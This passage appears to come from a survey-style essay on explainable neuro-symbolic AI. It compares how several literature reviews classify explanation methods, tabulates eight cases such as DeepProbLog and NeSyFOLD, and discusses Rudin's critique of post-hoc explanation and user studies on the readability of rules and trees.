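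The top of the scale also nearly describes a single design. Six of the seven studies in the upper three classes use Logical Neural Networks, in which each neuron stands for part of a logical formula. The neuron outputs a range for how true that part is, and the range stays wide if the system has too little information. In these networks, the calculation is the logical inference, so no translation is needed to connect them. A user might still find DeepProbLog's proof of a sum easier to understand than a large formula of this kind.

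The two reviews also chose their studies differently. Zhang and Sheng searched Google Scholar and ResearchGate for "neuro-symbolic" and similar phrases, without requiring that a paper try to explain anything. Twenty of their studies are about mathematics or symbolic regression, which looks for a formula that fits data. Others are about programming, chemistry or network security. Their result therefore describes neuro-symbolic AI as a whole, whereas Michel–Delétie and Sarker kept only papers that had trustworthiness as a central aim. The two results are compatible, even though low scores dominate in the first review and built-in explanations in the second.

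### How search terms and inclusion rules change the result

Michel–Delétie and Sarker found that many papers they considered neuro-symbolic never use the word, so a search for it would miss them. Searching for related words can also miss papers. Michel–Delétie and Sarker included "concept" among their keywords, but Stan and colleagues did not, which helps explain why the search by Stan and colleagues missed the original paper on concept bottlenecks. That search also accepted any word beginning with "knowledge" as a sign of symbolic content. The phrase "to the best of our knowledge" would be enough, so it is not surprising that the search returned nearly 50,000 records.

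Inclusion rules affect the counts even more directly, which is easiest to see by comparing the same two years. For 2021 and 2022, Stan and colleagues count 75 studies, of which 29 (39 per cent) are extraction, 13 (17 per cent) injection and 33 (44 per cent) hybrid. In the review by Michel–Delétie and Sarker, after-the-fact methods make up only 24 per cent, or 16 per cent with rule learning. This is probably because the review includes only methods in which symbols play an active part, which would exclude a surrogate whose rules are only an output.

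The same condition affects injection. Michel–Delétie and Sarker excluded a paper that imposed rule-like constraints during training to make a model fairer, because they considered its use of symbols too narrow. Stan and colleagues, by contrast, treat penalties for breaking rules as a standard form of injection, and injection makes up a quarter of their corpus. Zhang and Sheng mention several papers that propose loss functions for neuro-symbolic learning, but say that these did not improve interpretability.

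The counts also depend on the categories each review uses. In the review by Ciatto and co-authors, extraction has a small majority over injection, with 53 per cent of the 249 methods. But according to Stan and colleagues, that review has no separate category for hybrids. If we remove the hybrids from Stan and colleagues' own corpus, extraction accounts for 79 of the remaining 150 studies, which is also 53 per cent. The two reviews therefore agree closely on the categories they share, but extraction has a majority only if hybrids, the largest group, are left out.

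### Where there is a majority

Built-in explanations appear to be more common than after-the-fact ones, but how much more depends on what counts as built-in. They have a clear majority in the review by Michel–Delétie and Sarker, whose inclusion rule favours them. In the corpus of Stan and colleagues, hybrids are the largest group but make up less than half, so built-in methods have a majority only if one also counts at least some of the injection methods. After-the-fact methods have shares between 16 and 29 per cent in the two reviews over their full periods.

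Model-specific methods have the largest majority, at 74 per cent without rule learning and 82 per cent with it. These figures come from a single small review, but a similar majority is likely wherever built-in explanations are common. A review with more surrogates would probably include more model-agnostic methods.

The counts don't reliably show whether local or global explanations are more common. Local explanations lead by a few papers if rule learning is excluded, but global ones lead if it is included. The comparison is also less meaningful because some methods, such as entropy-based logic networks and monotonic graph networks, provide both.

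Rules are probably the most common symbolic structure. Michel–Delétie and Sarker count 13 papers that use logic, 10 that use graphs and 13 that use something else, such as programs or descriptions of objects. This count, too, omits the 16 papers on rule learning. Those papers produce rules or decision trees, so if they count as logic, logic has 29 of 52 papers, or 56 per cent. Stan and colleagues also find that rule sets and decision trees remain the dominant form of explanation, while logic and programs are growing in language processing and planning. The nearly even split among the other 36 papers suggests that rules lead largely because of methods designed to learn them.

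## What the eight cases share, where they differ, and why no single approach has prevailed

Review counts show which kinds of explanation are common, but not what readers get from each kind. The table compares the eight cases on the four dimensions and lists what each explanation guarantees and leaves unexplained.

| Case | Form | Scope | Stage | Model dependence | Guarantee | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
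| DeepProbLog | proof | local | built-in | specific | answer follows from the predicted symbols | how the network reads an image |
| Language model with solver | proof or program | local | built-in | many language models, but only as part of the combined system | a proved answer follows from the formulas | why the model wrote these formulas |
| Entropy-based logic networks | rule over concepts | both | partly built-in | specific | none | how the network scores the concepts |
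| Monotonic graph networks | rules | both | extracted from a restricted network | specific | rules and network give the same output | how much each rule adds to a score |
| Interchange intervention training | program | global | during training | needs retraining and an alignment | exact match only if the added loss is zero for all pairs | how the aligned units get their values |
| NeSyFOLD and concept induction | rules; names of units | both; single units | after the fact | needs the activity of hidden units | none | what else the units respond to |
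| Formal explanations | smallest set of facts | local | after the fact | specific | these facts fix the answer | the steps that led to the answer |
| Black-box agents | contrast | local | after the fact | any agent with a simulator | none, only an estimated probability | the agent's own reasons |

### The step from raw data to symbols

Most of these explanations cover the symbolic step much better than the step that produces the symbols. With DeepProbLog, a solver or an entropy-based network, a reader can follow the reasoning from digits, formulas or concepts to the answer, but can't see how a network arrived at those symbols. Formal explanations go back to the pixels, but a set of pixels that guarantees the output "9" doesn't show why the network classifies them as a 9. In the agent's case, a trained classifier detects whether there is a skull on the left, and nothing explains how it does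 so.

Monotonic graph networks avoid the problem because their input already consists of symbols. Interchange intervention training and concept induction establish what certain units inside the network represent, but don't explain how the earlier layers compute those units' values.

The gap exists because nobody knows how to write good rules for this step, which is why researchers use a network for it. If someone could write a short, readable list of rules for recognising a handwritten 9, the system wouldn't need a network there.

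In *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues (2019) point out that adding outside knowledge doesn't close the gap between an explanation and the network's computation either. If a network gives the final answer and a separate reasoner explains it using rules written by people, the explanation describes what the network should have concluded, because nothing connects the rules to its computation. If the reasoner gives the answer instead, the explanation accounts for the answer but not for how the network detected the features. Bennetot and colleagues propose extracting the rules from one network and using them to constrain a second. They left tests on realistic data to future work, and NeSyFOLD's low fidelity on rooms shows that this extraction can be hard.

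How much the gap matters depends on whether people can check the symbols themselves. Anyone can compare "A is a 1" with the image, and a radiologist can look for the bone spur, without knowing how the network recognises either. A loan officer can check "steady income" only by reading the pay slips, which the network was supposed to do for them. Stan and colleagues say that matching concepts to a network's internal representations is often the bottleneck in such systems, and that successful systems typically use a small vocabulary chosen for the task.

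### Rudin's argument against after-the-fact explanation

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black boxes after the fact when the stakes are high, and should use readable models instead. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A separate explanation cannot match a black box everywhere. If it did, people could use the explanation and discard the black box.
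2. Where the two differ, the explanation misleads people about the reasons for a decision.
3. Readable models are often just as accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful features, so there is usually no need for a black box.
4. People should therefore use readable models for high-stakes decisions.

Michel–Delétie and Sarker cite her warning that after-the-fact explanations can mislead, and Stan and colleagues list her among the researchers who consider the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth.

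The claim that a separate explanation cannot match its model is plausible for surrogates such as NeSyFOLD's rules. Monotonic graph networks are only an apparent counterexample. Their rules match the network on every input, but the network has to be restricted first, so it is not an ordinary black box. Because the match is exact, one could in principle run the rules and discard the network, as Rudin's argument implies.

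Formal explanations are a better counterexample because they don't imitate the model. They show that an after-the-fact explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, "these pixels guarantee the answer" covers only a small part of what the system does, but it is true of that part. A sound rule is also true of the part it covers.

The bank's surrogate shows how a separate explanation can mislead, but built-in explanations can also mislead because of reasoning shortcuts and concept leakage. Rudin could fairly reply that a hybrid containing an opaque network isn't the kind of readable model she recommends, but most of the built-in explanations in the table would then fail her standard too.

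Users can still make mistakes with a fully readable model. Stan and colleagues describe experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors (2021) with 3,800 participants. People who saw a transparent model were worse at detecting and correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information and stayed too close to the model's estimate. The explanations they saw were accurate, so faithfulness would not have solved this problem.

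The evidence on whether readable designs reduce accuracy is mixed. Concept bottlenecks lost accuracy on bird images but not on x-rays, and non-negative weights reduced accuracy substantially only where the rules had exceptions. A readable design seems to lose little accuracy when its restrictions suit the task.

In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) compare neural networks with decision trees on tables of meaningful features, where readable models should do well. The networks were 94.7 per cent accurate on heart disease and 86.0 per cent on loans, while trees learned directly from the data reached only 82.0 and 80.5 per cent. This is evidence against Rudin's claim but doesn't refute it, because the trees came from C4.5, a classic algorithm, and newer methods might do better.

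### Whether disclosure is enough

Michel–Delétie and Sarker also report a reply to this kind of objection. Gilpin and co-authors argued that people who give after-the-fact explanations must clearly tell users how those explanations may be limited. On this view, an approximation is acceptable as long as nobody presents it as the model's actual reasoning.

It is less clear what the bank should disclose. It could announce that its surrogate agrees with the network on 95 per cent of applicants, but this would hide that the surrogate is wrong about every low-debt Riverside resident with a low income and every low-debt applicant from elsewhere with a high income. Separate figures for each district would also hide the problem, because among low-debt applicants the surrogate agrees with the network on 28 of 30 in Riverside and 27 of 30 elsewhere. The errors become obvious only if someone breaks the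 figures down by district and income together.

Stan and colleagues recommend measuring fidelity for each group and re-extracting the rules at regular intervals, because a surrogate can become less accurate over time. Measuring fidelity by group helps only if the analyst thinks of the right groups.

Approximations are more useful when someone tests them as hypotheses. Dalal and colleagues tested the names of neurons on new images and rejected many of the names. The bank's surrogate implies that income matters, but an analyst could test this by raising the income on an application and would see that the decision stays the same. The case for disclosure is therefore good for developers and auditors, who can query the model, but much weaker for an applicant who receives one letter and cannot run any tests.

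### How researchers measure explanations

According to Michel–Delétie and Sarker, researchers generally assess the interpretability of their own systems. When they do measure it, they mostly use one of five approaches. For each approach, the earlier cases include a good score that hid a problem.

| Measure | What it checks | A good score that hides a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | whether extracted rules give the network's answers | the bank's surrogate scores 95% but cites income, which the network ignores |
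| Rule size | how much a person has to read | NeSyViT needs only 14 conditions for ten kinds of room, but identifies a home office by two units named after beds |
| Concept accuracy | whether the symbols have the right values | the bank's leaky concepts are all correct after rounding, but their exact scores reveal the district |
| Interventions | whether internal states play their stated roles | one network matched its program on 99.5% of swaps between training inputs, but on 16.9% between test inputs |
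| User studies | whether people can use or accept the explanation | participants approved of SELOR's reasons without knowing whether the model had used them |

No single measure applies to all eight cases. Fidelity makes little sense for DeepProbLog, which computes its answers from the proofs, or for concept induction, whose names don't predict the network's answers. Concept accuracy requires concepts with known true values, which a purely extracted rule set may not have.

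Researchers also measure the same property in different ways. NeSyFOLD's developers counted conditions, whereas Confalonieri and colleagues scored a decision tree by

U = α · n/5 + (1 − α) · b/25

where n is the number of leaves, b the number of branches on the paths to them, and α sets the balance between the two. The constants come from an earlier study of how people read trees. Take two trees with eight leaves and α = 0.5. In a balanced tree, each path has three branches, so b = 24 and U = 1.28. In a tree that splits off one leaf at a time, the paths have 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7 branches, so b = 35 and U = 1.50. Counting leaves would treat the two trees as equally complex.

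### Does logical form matter to readers?

Formulas with the same meaning can look different. Entropy-based networks describe a class as a list of alternatives, such as "(A and B) or (C and D)". Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, and many researchers assume it is the easiest form for people to read. *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* (Booth, Muise and Shah, 2019) tested this assumption by comparing it with other forms.

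They recruited 25 people and asked each 60 questions about highway driving, emergency triage and a hand game. Each question described a situation and gave a rule, in one of eight logical forms, for when an agent takes a certain action. Participants had to decide whether the agent would act. Some agents behaved unreasonably, for example by merging left when there was a car on the left, so participants could not rely on common sense.

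They answered 92.6 per cent of the questions correctly, in an average of 32.5 seconds. Disjunctive normal form had no significant advantage in accuracy, speed or confidence. The subject of the question affected all three. Longer formulas took more time and lowered confidence, but did not significantly affect accuracy.

Formulas that negated whole groups of conditions did affect accuracy, but the statistical evidence for this is weak (p = 0.046). Booth and colleagues ran 24 tests (eight factors on three measures), and about one of them would fall below 0.05 by chance. Still, 23 of the 25 participants named "none of" as particularly hard, which supports the advice to avoid such phrases.

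Nearly all the answers were right, so the study had little room to detect differences in accuracy. It also left out two logical forms because people in a pilot study had refused to work through their very long formulas. The result therefore suggests that form matters little when formulas are short, but it doesn't show that people could understand the 418 conditions NeSyFOLD needed for traffic signs.

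### Trees with more familiar terms

Confalonieri and colleagues changed the vocabulary of an explanation instead. They started from Trepan, an algorithm that queries a trained network and fits a decision tree to its answers. At each branch, Trepan generally chooses the feature that most reduces the uncertainty about the answer, a reduction known as information gain. Their version, Trepan Reloaded, also consults an ontology, which is a formal hierarchy of the concepts in a field, and prefers features that correspond to general concepts. It uses

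adjusted gain = (1 − IC) · gain, where IC = 1 − ln(s)/ln(N)

Here N is the number of concepts in the ontology and s is the number that fall under the feature's concept. In a small example with 13 concepts, "loan applicant" has s = 2, so IC is 0.73 and the feature keeps 27 per cent of its gain. Features with more general concepts have a larger s and keep more of their gain. A feature that isn't in the ontology gets a gain of zero.

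They tested the trees on 63 volunteers, who were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. Participants didn't know which algorithm had produced a tree. The tasks included classifying a person with the tree, judging statements such as "your level of education affects your eligibility for a loan", and saying what someone could do to change the decision.

| Task | Right answers, Trepan (%) | Right answers, with ontology (%) | Time, Trepan (s) | Time, with ontology (s) |
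|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a person | 87 | 94 | 43 | 24 |
| Judge a statement | 78 | 90 | 28 | 21 |
| Find a way to change the decision | 49 | 67 | 117 | 58 |

All these differences were statistically significant in simple tests, but a more detailed analysis of the last task found better answers only for loans. Fidelity fell by 0.1 percentage points for loans and 1.1 for heart disease. The published percentages for heart disease are consistent with a test set of 93 patients, which would mean the trees differed in fidelity by a single patient.

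The improved trees can omit factors the network used, and the fidelity figures don't measure this. The loan ontology contained no concept for credit history or education, so the new trees could not mention either. If the network refused someone because of a poor credit history, that person could receive a very clear tree that omits the reason. The questions tested only whether people understood the tree, not what they understood about the network.

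### Few studies, and hard to compare

Tests with users are rare. Stan and colleagues call them scarce in their corpus of 273 studies, and Michel–Delétie and Sarker found only five papers with user studies in theirs. One of the larger studies, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), had 286 participants and compared six kinds of explanation, including decision trees, feature importance and contrasts, with no explanation. It reports benefits of contrasts and shortcomings of confidence scores.

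Newer work has tested narrower questions. Neither the 2025 study of agents' goals nor Saribatur and colleagues' 2026 study of merged details compared the main symbolic forms.

These results can't be used to rank the approaches, because each study defined success differently. Booth and colleagues measured whether people could apply a rule, Lee and colleagues measured whether a reason seemed good, and Sreedharan and colleagues measured how fast people solved a game. Earlier studies of decision trees and rules had the same problem. Booth and colleagues report that one study of 51 non-experts found decision tables easiest to interpret, while two others favoured trees over rules. One of those two measured only accuracy, and the other measured only how understandable the models seemed.

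The choice of participants matters too. Michel–Delétie and Sarker cite evidence that explanations can help novices work with an AI system without necessarily helping experts. They also cite a finding that people who make decisions with an AI system can be faster but less accurate when it provides explanations. A test on students may therefore be a poor guide to how doctors or loan officers would use the same explanation.

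### Five possible reasons for the variety

The task strongly influences the form of an explanation. Rules about relations suit the prediction of missing facts in a knowledge graph, an arithmetic program suits a sum, and a missing precondition suits an agent's failed action. All four recommender systems that Stan and colleagues describe give graph paths as explanations, but their four language-processing examples give rules, labels, graph paths and pattern checks. Image classification alone has produced concept bottlenecks, extracted rules, named neurons and minimal sets of pixels, so the task cannot be the only influence.

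These image methods differ partly in what users need at the start. A concept bottleneck needs labelled concepts or a model that can supply them, while NeSyFOLD needs a trained network and images with marked objects. Someone who can't change a deployed model has to explain it after the fact, and Stan and colleagues recommend extraction for this. They recommend hybrids where people need to see the reasoning steps.

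Users also ask different questions. An auditor may want to know whether any rule mentions the district, while a refused applicant wants to know what to change. In Confalonieri and colleagues' study, people using the improved trees classified a person correctly 94 per cent of the time but found a way to change a decision only 67 per cent of the time. A contrast would have shown them directly what to change. Users' different needs are a good reason not to let one form of explanation replace the others, but they are a less convincing account of how the variety arose, because so few researchers tested what users needed.

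The cases most strongly support the idea that exactness reduces accuracy or generality. Monotonic graph networks have exact rules but cannot learn exceptions. Formal explanations come with proofs, but these can take hours for one image. NeSyFOLD works with an ordinary image classifier, but its rules may disagree with that classifier. The method for agents needs only a simulator, but it describes the task instead of the agent.

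DeepProbLog faces a similar trade-off in its symbolic part. Marra and colleagues note that the exact calculation behind such systems belongs to a class of counting problems with no known method that is fast in general, and that the compiled circuits can grow exponentially. Approximate methods are faster but less precise. Exactness doesn't always have a drawback, since the non-negative version of R-GCN often did better where the rules had no exceptions. But none of the eight methods gives a complete and exact explanation of an unrestricted network that works on raw data.

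The lack of a shared measure is a smaller part of why no single approach has prevailed. NeSyFOLD and ERIC both reported fidelity and rule size, so they can be compared, and NeSyFOLD did better on most datasets. A shared measure could therefore reduce the number of competing methods that do the same job. It would not show whether a proof is better than a contrastive explanation, because they answer different questions.

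Differences in terminology matter least. They make papers harder to find and compare, but the methods would still differ if everyone used the same words. Bennetot and colleagues list several definitions of "post-hoc". Some authors apply the term to methods for understanding a trained model's predictions, while others exclude methods that examine the model's internal states. Concept induction is post-hoc only under the broader definition. "Faithful" is also ambiguous, with three meanings among the eight cases.

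### Whether one pattern already dominates

One could object that the variety is mostly superficial. Built-in and model-specific explanations each have a clear majority in the review by Michel–Delétie and Sarker, and the eight cases underrepresent them because they were selected to be different. Tasks and users' questions could then largely explain the remaining variety in form and scope.

Several cases outside the built-in category also support this reading. Monotonic graph networks, interchange intervention training and NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp all involve changing the model to make it easier to explain. Of the eight methods, only the one for black-box agents doesn't constrain the design of the system it explains.

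The objection seems largely right that researchers prefer built-in methods, although the clearest majorities come from one small review whose inclusion rule favoured them. But "built-in" is too broad to be a single approach. DeepProbLog's answer follows from its proofs, an entropy-based network's prediction can contradict its own rule, and in SELOR an opaque network selects which rule to apply. A user who knows only that an explanation is built in doesn't know which of these cases applies. Built-in methods also don't help people who have to explain a model they cannot redesign or retrain.
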